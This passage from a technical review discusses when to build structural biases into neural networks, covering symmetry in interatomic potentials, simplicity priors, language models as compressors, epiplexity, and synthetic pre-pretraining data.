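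The effect seems too large for symmetry alone to explain. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three dimensions. By Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula for kernel methods, that would raise the exponent by about 3%, yet eSEN's exponent is nearly three times the plain network's. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suggest that symmetry does more than reduce the number of dimensions. But the networks also differ in other ways. The plain one, for example, got worse with more layers, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers.

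### A stronger unconstrained network

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a better unconstrained network called PET, which is based on the transformer and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, trained NequIP, an equivariant network, on the same three collections of materials as PET, which contain about 113 million structures in all.

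The results were almost equal. Both networks had an error score of 0.060 in predicting crystal structures, though PET needed its predictions averaged over rotated copies to reach it. In predicting thermal conductivity, PET had an error score of 0.119 and NequIP 0.129. PET had 730 million weights and NequIP 32 million, but the number of weights is a poor guide to the computation required because most of PET's weights take little computation to use.

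PET also did well against eSEN, the network with the best exponent in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison. On a collection of drug-like molecules and peptides, PET had lower energy errors on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. It made three times as many passes through the data, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was similar because each pass needed less.

At around 100 million structures, the best networks of both kinds perform about equally well, at least on these benchmarks. The exponents in the table are better read as properties of four particular designs than as measures of the value of symmetry itself. Kavanagh and colleagues report software improvements that make equivariant networks 5 to 10 times faster to train, so that a large one takes between 100 and 750 hours of GPU time.

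Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, also removed the usual rule that only nearby atoms interact directly. They gave a transformer the atoms' coordinates and let it learn which atoms to connect. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly as the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do. It dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), where engineers usually set the limit by hand. With a billion weights, the model was competitive with eSEN on some measures when given the same training computation.

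Attention is only an indirect sign of what a network has learned, so Kreiman and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial energies with a known dependence on distance. With little data, the fitted exponents were in the right order but clearly wrong in size. They moved towards the true values as data and model size increased, as one would expect if data were gradually replacing an inductive bias.

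### Which symmetries can copies teach?

Bigi's team estimated how many copies of a structure a model would need to learn each symmetry, assuming that a potential can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångströms. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can be anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms, so covering the sphere at that spacing takes about 20,000 rotated copies. Mirror symmetry takes only two copies. Large collections already contain similar groups of atoms at many different angles, so they need fewer rotated copies.

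Symmetry under reordering atoms is much harder to learn. The energy doesn't depend on the order in which the atoms are listed, but 30 neighbouring atoms have 30!, or about 3 × 10³², possible orders. Nearly all modern networks for this task therefore build in this symmetry, which they can do simply by adding up contributions from the neighbours. The number of orders probably overstates the difficulty, because a network may not need to see them all. Kreiman's team reports that this symmetry can also emerge from training, but doesn't recommend leaving it out when it is so easy to include.

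A network can't learn conservation of energy from rotated or reordered copies of its training data. It can guarantee conservation by predicting only the energy and calculating the forces from how the energy changes as atoms move. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but a simulation may then gain or lose energy. Bigi's team found that networks that predict forces directly often did worse in practical calculations, even when their test errors were as low as those of energy-conserving networks. They therefore pretrained PET with direct forces and then fine-tuned it with the constraint, so most of the training used the faster method and the final model still conserved energy.

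A symmetry learned almost exactly can still cause problems. When PET was used to search for the most stable forms of about 257,000 crystals, software detected the original symmetry in only 70% of the results under a strict tolerance, and in 88% under a looser one. Most physical predictions hardly changed, but automated software that relies on exact symmetry could go wrong.

### A true constraint that excludes the answer

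Equivariant networks describe the directions of neighbouring atoms at increasing levels of detail. The computation needed to combine these descriptions rises steeply, with the sixth power of the level in the simplest implementation, so designers rarely go above level four.

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) showed that an equivariant network with too few levels of detail can fail to learn a property. In a gold crystal, each atom's neighbours are arranged so symmetrically that the first few levels can't distinguish them from a uniform sphere. The team fitted an equivariant network to a property of gold that needs six levels, using one slightly disordered structure, and tested it on 99 others. The network often did no better than predicting zero for the parts of the property above its own level, but it succeeded when it had enough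 levels.

The symmetry was exactly right, but the version of it that was practical to compute ruled out the correct answer, just as allowing only "and" rules did for some lamps. PET has no such cutoff. Abbott and colleagues found that it matched or beat specialised models on several properties that depend on direction, and that larger versions obeyed the symmetry more closely. PET was slower to learn quantities whose sign behaves unusually under reflection.

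### When each observation is expensive

Not every field has a dataset as large as 113 million calculated structures. Lavie and colleagues note that some particle decays are rare, and that labelling other data may require a long simulation. For such cases, they recommend building in known symmetries, reusing models trained on related data and choosing carefully which examples to label.

Labelling medical scans is expensive too, because an expert has to mark each one by hand. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) describes a network for outlining brain tumours that treats large and small versions of the same shape alike. Its outlines scored 0.882 for overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network scored 0.846, even though it was the only one also trained on transformed copies of the scans. The scores varied a great deal between scans, but the new network's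 advantage was considerable when both had only a few training examples.

In other fields, the slow part is checking an answer. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods relying on data alone will struggle as checking takes longer. If each check takes an hour, a million checks would take 114 years one after another, or about six weeks on a thousand machines in parallel. Running that many checks at once is realistic for testing software but less so for chemical synthesis.

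A bias matters most when few attempts can be checked. If a model's attempts succeed 1% of the time, ten checks give about a 10% chance of at least one success. A bias that raises the success rate to 5% increases that chance to about 40%. With a thousand checks, at least one success is almost certain either way.

The paper tests the idea on *kernel engineering*, where the goal is to write fast, low-level programs for graphics processors. Compiling and measuring each attempt takes minutes. The bias is written advice from experts, which changes depending on whether the last attempt failed to compile, crashed or gave wrong results. On 100 problems, this advice raised the share of correct programs from 21% to 33% for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2% to 12% for Qwen3-30B. It did little to make the programs faster.

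A version of Qwen3-30B with extra training on code scored 22% without the advice and 23% with it. The extra training data had replaced nearly all of the bias that the advice supplied, even though checking was just as slow. Slow feedback on a task is therefore less of a barrier if a model can learn the relevant skills from plentiful data elsewhere. The advice was also given in the prompt and did not change the network, so the result is weak evidence for building special architectures.

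### When to build structure in

The evidence supports building in a constraint if it is exactly true, adds little computation and would take more examples to learn than anyone can supply. The rule that the order in which atoms are listed doesn't matter meets all three conditions. Rotational symmetry is always exact, but whether it is worth building in depends on how much computation the equivariant network adds and how much data is available. It usually is worth it with a few hundred labelled scans or simulations, but with 100 million structures an engineer can reasonably choose whichever network runs faster.

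Energy conservation is an exception. Building it in can be worth two or three times the computation even when data are plentiful, because small violations build up over a long simulation and ordinary test errors don't reveal them. A built-in symmetry is also safer if a network will face inputs unlike its training data, where learned symmetries are least reliable. If an assumption is only roughly true, or is exact but takes so much computation that only a simplified version can be built in, it is better to teach it through transformed copies of the training data or a soft bias.

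These results give much less support to Marcus's proposal to build in knowledge of objects, causes or other minds, because nobody can define an object as exactly as a physicist can define a symmetry.

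## Whether one general preference for simplicity is enough, from 2023

Rotational symmetry is a useful bias for a network trained on molecules but not for a language model. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a much more general bias, a preference for answers with short descriptions, lets a single kind of learner do well on most real problems. Their reasons are that real data are compressible and that neural networks already tend toward compressible answers.

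### Why random labels defeat every learner

Few strings have short descriptions, because there are few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs of 980 bits or less. The chance that some program can shorten a record of 1,000 coin tosses by at least 20 bits is therefore less than one in 500,000. Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible labellings, and nearly all of them are similarly hard to compress.

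Real data have structure that makes them easier to compress. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled its contents at random, the same software could only compress it to 837 megabytes. Much of the saving therefore came from the order of the text.

They also proved a version of the no free lunch theorem that uses Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose n labels are random choices from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has an average loss, in bits per label, of at least

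log₂C − (K + 2 log₂K + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n

where K is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. With two classes, guessing loses 1 bit per label. If there are a million labels, then at 95% confidence no classifier of 10,000 bits can get below about 0.99. This is true even of labels that the classifier has already seen. A short classifier that fitted them well would provide a compressed copy of them, and random labels almost never have one.

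Conversely, if a short classifier fits the labels well, the labels must be compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to show that labels are compressible in standard image datasets and in most of the tabular datasets they tried.

### What a short solution guarantees

Compressible labels are useful to a learner because short rules come with a guarantee, much like the one that Zhu and colleagues proved for models trained with rewards. Let R̂ be a rule's error rate on n training examples and R its error rate on new examples from the same source. If the rule takes K bits to state, in a code that someone fixed before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

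R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n)

For a single rule, the chance that R exceeds R̂ by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). If each rule of K bits is allowed a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K), then in a suitable code these probabilities add up to at most δ, so the guarantee covers all rules at once. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for t gives the formula.

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a solution that can be described in 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 8.3 percentage points. The limit rises to 26 points for 10,000 bits and 83 points for 100,000 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network with millions of weights can still have a short description if training adjusts only a few numbers, like the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained.

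Wilson cites a network with millions of weights whose error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is provably at most 16.6% with 95% confidence. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so by the formula above, a network with no training errors would need a description of at most about 4,000 bits to get this guarantee. Well-trained networks have an error of around 6% on the same task, so the guarantee is loose but still informative.

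*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that no known theorem connects the simplicity of individual models to how well they generalise. The formula's proof never uses simplicity, even though the formula looks like such a theorem. The proof requires only that someone assign codes to the rules in advance, and they could give a short code to any rule, however strange. Only a few rules can have short codes, so the guarantee is useful only if those rules happen to fit real data.

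The formula also applies only after a learner has found a rule. A hidden parity of 50 switches takes about 50 bits to state, so a parity that fitted 50,000 examples would be reliable to within about 2 percentage points. But gradient descent can't find it in any realistic amount of time, so networks can't have a general preference for short programs.

### Do networks prefer short answers?

Goldblum and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on tables of data on subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. The network's built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels were useless here, because the features had no spatial arrangement. The network still performed well, and the guarantee from the formula was close to its measured error, so it must have found short solutions. A method designed for tables might still have done better.

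They then measured the probabilities GPT-3 gave to number sequences. The sequences came from formulas that used only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i, which starts at 0. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its shortest formula got longer. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

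As with Solomonoff's prior, what counts as simple depends on the language. With these operations, 1, 2, 4, 7 has a short formula, but no formula gives a sequence that doubles forever, because the operations can't produce exponential growth. Sterkenburg points out more generally that every computable predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so any learner can be said to prefer simplicity in some language. The claim about neural networks is therefore informative only if it specifies a measure by which both their answers and real data are simple.

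GPT-3's preference for simplicity could have come from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with untrained copies of GPT-2, which had random weights. They used these networks to generate binary sequences, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that repeats to fill it. For sequences of length 10, simple patterns were exponentially more likely than complex ones. For sequences of length 100, the average complexity was 98.36 for coin tosses, about 98.0 for the untrained networks and between 46 and 61 for trained ones.

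The difference between 98.36 and 98.0 is statistically significant because there were 100,000 sequences of each kind, but it is tiny. However, a small difference in averages can come from a few extreme outputs. If four outputs in a thousand consisted of a single repeated symbol, the average would fall by about this much, and coin tosses would almost never produce even one such output. So untrained networks do have a preference for repetition, but nearly all of the preference in trained models comes from training.

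### How much of the starting bias survives training

Wilson attributes most of a network's preference for simplicity to its architecture rather than to the optimizer. The most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the data. That network generalised about as well as networks trained with gradient descent.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that the training method matters a great deal in some settings. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied only the overall size of the random starting weights. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every starting size, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. The range was only 4.3 points with the Adam optimizer and zero with a well-tuned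 conventional recipe, which reached 94.2% accuracy.

Networks that fit the same data can therefore differ enormously, and a good training recipe removes at least some of the differences they start with. Tests on untrained networks are thus a poor guide to the bias of a trained model. Wilson could still be right, because a preference shared by networks of every starting size could have survived training.

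Some ingredients of a good recipe may themselves favour simplicity. One is weight decay, which keeps weights small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall size of the weights is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Wilson adds that larger models often compress to fewer bits than smaller ones, so adding weights can strengthen the bias towards short solutions.

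### One learner for small and large datasets

Engineers usually choose a small, constrained network when data are scarce and a flexible one when data are plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two by averaging the outputs of a Vision Transformer and GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network. They penalized the transformer's share of the average, so the combination relied on the transformer only if the data justified it.

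| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| Vision Transformer | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two datasets and came within about three points on the other. However, people had designed both networks, including the convolutions in GoogLeNet. The experiment shows that a learner can have several biases and use the data to choose between them, but not that it can learn without them.

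Such a choice takes little data. Suppose an engineer tries 100 million different networks and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. Specifying one of 100 million networks takes only 27 bits, and Goldblum and colleagues calculate with 99% confidence that the chosen network's error on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on the held-out examples. A specialised architecture can also be short to describe, as with one image classifier that was close to the state of the art and fits in 280 characters of code. The main obstacle would be the computation needed to train all the candidates.

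Wilson goes further and calls hard constraints unnecessary and arguably undesirable. In one cited experiment, networks with a soft bias towards rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as networks with the symmetry built in, and learned to obey it almost exactly from very little data. When a symmetry was only approximate, the networks with the soft bias did much better. Wilson's advice is good for approximate assumptions but too strong for exact ones that are easy to build in, such as the rule that the order of atoms doesn't matter.

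### Language models as compressors

If simplicity is a general bias, a model trained on one kind of data should be able to compress other kinds. Any model that predicts the next symbol can be used to compress data. A method called arithmetic coding stores each symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that symbol, and a receiver with the same model can decode the result. A language model's training loss is therefore the compressed length of its training text, so a model that learns to predict the text better also compresses it better.

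*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.

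These figures leave out the model itself. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes and each dataset was one gigabyte, so including the model makes the total about 140 times larger than the original data. The sender could instead transmit the short training program and have the receiver repeat the training as the data arrive. That usually gives a much shorter description, but it takes far more computation.

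Smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia compressed text much better than other kinds of data. One with 200,000 weights nearly doubled the size of the images. A transformer architecture is therefore not enough by itself to produce a general compressor. Chinchilla's advantage must have come from its size and its more varied training data, which let it pick up new patterns from the material it was compressing.

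Even large models transfer less well than the original results suggested. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) notes that earlier tests used 8-bit sound, which is much lower quality than CD audio. It tested Llama 2, a text-trained model with 7 billion weights, on twelve collections of recordings. Llama 2 beat FLAC on only one, a set of 8-bit spoken digits. On 24-bit commercial music, it compressed files by a factor of 1.07, compared with 1.63 for FLAC.

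Transformers with only 90 million weights did much better when Long and colleagues trained them on audio. The models beat FLAC on every 8-bit and 16-bit collection but not on 24-bit music, which they compressed by a factor of 1.48. The extra bits in 24-bit recordings may be mostly noise, which no model can learn to compress.

*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) found a similar pattern when the model's size was counted as part of the compressed data. Networks with a few million weights, trained on 165 gigabytes of data, compressed unfamiliar audio to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. They could learn several kinds of data at once, but they generally did poorly on kinds they hadn't been trained on. Together these results support a general architecture more strongly than a general trained model. The same design can learn text, images or sound, but much of what it learns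 from one helps little with another.

### Tuning a network to one task

A general architecture might still be a compromise that is not ideal for any task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by tuning a transformer's activation functions to one task, then freezing them and training new networks. They built the functions from straight segments and adjusted them by gradient descent. Eight networks with different starting weights shared the same functions during tuning, so that the functions would suit the task rather than one set of weights.

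The new networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than standard transformers. On some tasks, they also reached perfect accuracy when standard transformers did not, and their results depended much less on the random starting weights. Few of these benefits transferred to other tasks. Curves tuned for addition helped with adding reversed numbers, but many curves did worse than the standard ones on tasks they weren't tuned for.

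The tuned networks also got better at copying lists longer than those they had trained on, though they still made mistakes. Their weights were trained on lists of up to 10 items, but their curves had been adjusted using lists of up to 15. Some of the improvement on lists of 16 to 20 items therefore came from the longer lists used to shape the architecture.

The gains on ordinary language were small. For a collection of children's stories, tuning changed next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point at ten of the twelve model sizes. The curves also transferred well between collections of English text and computer code, which suggests that standard transformers already suit these data fairly well.

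The November study by Teney and colleagues, in which 128 tuned numbers improved results on seven datasets, covered over 6,000 small language models. It showed that the benefits can be specific to one type of task. On mathematics questions, curves tuned to all 56 types together raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while curves tuned to single types raised it by 3.5 to 7.5 points. Curves tuned on randomly scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about token order.

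In another test, the team froze most of a network at its random starting weights and trained only the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back. Accuracy on mathematics was 22.3% with standard curves and 39.5% with tuned ones. When they trained the whole network, the scores were 86.2% and 87.0%. The tuned curves evidently supplied useful structure from the start, but a network could learn most of it through ordinary training.

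These language models were all small, and the November study measured only how well they predicted held-out text or answered short mathematics questions. Teney and colleagues also cite evidence that architecture can matter less as models grow, though the gains they found persisted in somewhat deeper models trained on more data.

### A good general bias and the best one

Teney and colleagues mostly answer a different question from Goldblum and colleagues, though they present their results as a challenge to Goldblum's view. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that one flexible architecture can do well on a wide range of real data, but they don't show that it learns any particular kind of data as efficiently as possible. Teney and colleagues show that it often learns less efficiently than it could, at least in small models, and that the shortfall is largest on exact tasks such as arithmetic.

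A preference for simplicity is also too vague to help an engineer choose a network. Standard and tuned transformers may both favour short solutions, yet one learns addition two or three times faster than the other. Teney and colleagues note that most measures of complexity are too coarse to distinguish between architectures like these.

However, the experiments give little support to building in knowledge by hand. Gradient descent learned from data which curves suited addition or Wikipedia. At 16 bits each, 128 numbers come to only 2,048 bits, a trivial amount beside the information in a training corpus. If a useful bias is this short, a general method can discover it, as Goldblum's calculation about choosing between architectures suggests.

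That method still needs a starting bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that neither experience nor evolution can supply one from nothing. In these experiments, the starting bias included the team's decision to adjust only the curves, but it was general enough to produce better networks for stories, program code and arithmetic.

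## Computation as a source of learnable information, 2025–2026

A network can acquire useful biases from data, but good text is limited, so developers also train models on data that a program or another model generates. According to the *data-processing inequality*, processing data never increases the information they contain about something else, which seems to imply that generated data can't add anything.

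If a witness reports the result of a coin toss in another room and is right 90% of the time, the report contains 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and rewording or analyzing it can't add any. Likewise, generated text can't teach a model a stranger's blood type if neither the original data nor the generating program contains it.

Similar theorems limit how much information computation can add. The output of a deterministic program has no more entropy than its input, and its Kolmogorov complexity can exceed the input's by little more than the length of the program. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing itself, because a short program could reproduce its megabytes of weights by repeating the training with the same random seed.

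These theorems are correct, but they don't account for the amount of computation required to use information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-usable Information* gives the example of encryption. An encrypted text contains the same information as the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use that information. Decrypting the text is a form of processing that increases the information such a reader can use.

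### Structure and noise for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues went further in January 2026 by separating the structure a learner can use from the noise it can't predict. They consider only programs that can generate sample data, and calculate the probability of any given data, within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to state the data X with the program's help. This is a two-part description length with a time limit. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is their *time-bounded entropy*.

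Three kinds of data, each a million bits long, show how the two parts differ.

| Data | Best program within the time limit | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | "0 and 1 are equally likely" | Very small | 1,000,000 bits |
| 0 and 1 in alternation, with a random first bit | "Alternate" | Very small | 1 bit |
| Output of a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed | "0 and 1 are equally likely" | Very small | About 1,000,000 bits |

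If the generator's program is 5,000 bits long, an observer with time to try every seed would need only about 5,128 bits to describe the last row. For a realistic learner, computation has created nearly a million bits of information, but they are all noise.

Data have high epiplexity only if a long program can predict them much better than a short one in the time available. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the measure, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A very short program could list them by testing every possible string of symbols, but this would take far too long. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores the most reusable parts of mathematics.

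Finzi and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, epiplexity can grow without limit as data get longer, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, which is very slow. The evidence that real data contain much more structure than this comes from training neural networks on them.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits of information each one learned in training. A model's training loss is the compressed length of its data, so the area under the loss curve is the number of bits a receiver would need to repeat the training and recover both the data and the trained network. They then subtract the bits the trained network would need to encode the same data, which leaves an estimate of the information in the network alone.

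For example, suppose a network's losses over a billion training tokens add up to 4 billion bits, and the trained network could encode those tokens in 3.5 billion. The estimated epiplexity is the difference, 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes. The estimate is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost immediately.

This method is only a rough guide, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not be an upper limit. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more rigorous method. A student network generates candidate training examples for itself, a teacher network trained on real data selects among them, and the code records only the selections. Suppose the next token is A or B. The teacher assigns each a probability of 50%, but the student assigns A 75%. Encoding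 the actual token with the student's probabilities takes 1.21 bits on average. Recording the teacher's selection takes only about 0.21 bits per token in large batches, because it only corrects the student's error.

Qiu and colleagues applied this method to several kinds of data, using 5 billion tokens of each. Random and repeating strings contained little learnable structure, images much more, and text the most. Estimates from the loss curve are usually several times higher, but Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

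### Automata, chess and images

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule takes eight bits to specify, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row.

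Rule 15 only shifts and inverts the row, so the models learned it quickly and the data had low epiplexity and low entropy. The models couldn't predict rule 30's output at all, so it had maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more, and the epiplexity was high. The three generating programs differed by at most eight bits and used the same amount of computation. The structure in the output therefore depends on what a program does, and the program's length is a poor guide to it.

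The amount of learnable information also depends on the learner's resources. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that can't simulate every step can learn to recognise these patterns and predict their collisions. In a further experiment, one type of model could work through the intermediate rows instead. With enough computation, it did better than a model that predicted the result directly, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. A program that simulates the rule is shorter than one that describes all the patterns it produces.

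A model trained to match a generator's output can also learn a method that the generator never used. A mystery writer can choose the murderer before starting the book, but a reader who wants to predict the name must work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version in which a table gave the probability of each of eight symbols following another, and the model saw only part of the table. The model learned to look up the visible probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The generator never had to estimate anything because it had the whole table.

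The order of two pieces of data doesn't change their total information for an observer with unlimited computation, but it can matter a great deal for a real learner. It is easy to predict the product of two primes from the primes, but predicting the primes from their product requires factoring. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave it higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from this order were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

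In another comparison, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, even though the images contained the most total information. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. This helps explain why language models succeeded before video models, although LeCun counted far more bits in video. However, researchers already knew which models had succeeded, so the comparison did not predict the outcome. The estimates also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Converting images into tokens that represent larger features raised their epiplexity considerably.

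### Teaching a prior with automata

If a short program can generate structure, a network might learn something useful from its output before training on any text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The update rule was a small neural network with random weights, and every training sequence used a new one, so the language model had to infer the rule from the sequence itself to predict what came next. Lee and colleagues kept only sequences that the compression program gzip could not shrink below half their original size, which excluded the simplest patterns.

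They trained models first on 164 million of these tokens and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. This lowered perplexity by 4–6% in the main tests. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict as the real ones, and a 5% reduction means about 0.07 fewer bits per token. The models also reached the final loss of ordinary models with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Starting with the automata gave 5% lower perplexity than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

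In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that much of the benefit depended on how the ordinary model used for comparison was initialized. They reproduced one of the experiments with a model of 400 million weights, and pre-pretraining on automata data lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Changing the size of the random starting weights in the layer that translates tokens into numbers then improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

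The comparison may also have been unfair to the models that started with web text. Earlier studies, including this one, reset the optimizer between the first and second stages, even when both used text. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made the final loss worse.

With total computation held fixed, training first on generated data never beat training only on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Training on the automata in addition to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears, did help, but with the best starting weights the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Models also got worse at predicting the automata once training on text began. Mixing in the generated data throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve predictions of text.

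Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights, first on a formal language of matching brackets and then on as many as 100 billion tokens of text. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while the same model trained without the brackets averaged 62.0% after 84 billion. In shorter runs, training first on data from cellular automata raised scores by an average of 1.2 points and training first on brackets raised them by 1.3, while an extra first stage of ordinary text made little difference.

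Most of these results come from single training runs, and Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test the change to the starting weights that removed the benefit for Stern's team. The measures also differ, with Yamaguchi's team reporting benchmark scores and Stern's mainly reporting how well models predict text. A small gain on some tasks at large scale may therefore be real. There is stronger evidence that generated data help when text is very scarce, but only weak evidence that they are better than text.

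### Documents from documents

A generator can also learn from the text that a developer already has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, developed a method with three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a research paper and computer code that implements its method.
2. Train a language model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
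3. Give this model documents from the original collection, and add the new documents it writes to the training data.

Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens, but used only 50 billion tokens of unique real text. Adding the generated documents worked consistently better than repeating the real ones 20 times. It also produced a substantial part of the improvement from using 20 times as much real text. All three approaches used the same amount of computation for the final training.

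The data-processing inequality still applies here. No other model supplied information, so the new documents could not add reliable facts about the world that the original collection lacked. But ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, and the new documents turn connections between the original ones into text that a model can learn from. A useful further test would compare this method with the strong weight decay and model averaging that Kim and colleagues used, which also get more from a fixed amount of text.

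### Copying a prior into a network

Other researchers start with a prior that someone has written down. In cognitive science, a Bayesian model can learn a concept from a few examples because it gives high prior probabilities to simple symbolic rules. Such models work poorly on messy real data, which neural networks handle well, though the networks usually need many examples. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) combined the two approaches in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They generated many small language-learning tasks from a Bayesian model and used them for *meta-learning*, the training on many related tasks that gave Bencomo and colleagues' networks better starting weights. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same method to concepts, drawing each task from a symbolic prior.

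Networks trained in this way may not acquire the prior their designers intended. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that they learn reusable mechanisms instead of a general preference for simplicity. In some cases, meta-training on a single formal language was enough to produce the benefit. One language can't show how probability is distributed over many, so at least in those cases the benefit must have come from something else.

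The results for the bracket language were similarly surprising. Hu and colleagues had chosen it because matching brackets resemble nested grammar, but Yamaguchi's team found no consistent improvement in grammar. The models improved more reliably at retrieving words from much earlier in a passage, an ability also needed to match a closing bracket to its opening one.

### Did the data or the designer supply the prior?

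People who favour learning from data can point out that all these networks acquired their biases through ordinary training, without hand-set weights or a specially designed architecture. People who favour built-in structure can reply that someone chose the generator, just as someone has to know the hidden subset before writing out the intermediate steps of a parity problem.

The second reading fits McCoy and Griffiths best, because they aimed to transfer a prior that already existed in symbolic form. The first fits Yang's team best, because the new documents came from a model trained on existing text, and people supplied little more than a way to find related documents. The cellular automata fall between the two. Lee and colleagues chose the grid, the form of the rules and the level of complexity, but random numbers determined each rule, and none of these choices described a language.

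Epiplexity helps separate what a designer contributes from what computation contributes. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a program that simulates financial crises and a risk model that learns from its output. If the risk model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output can collapse, because there may be little left to discover. But this happens only if the learner has time to use the code. For example, the designer supplies eight bits to specify rule 54, and running the rule reveals moving patterns. Someone who knows the rule but can't run it for 48 steps still benefits from learning about those patterns.

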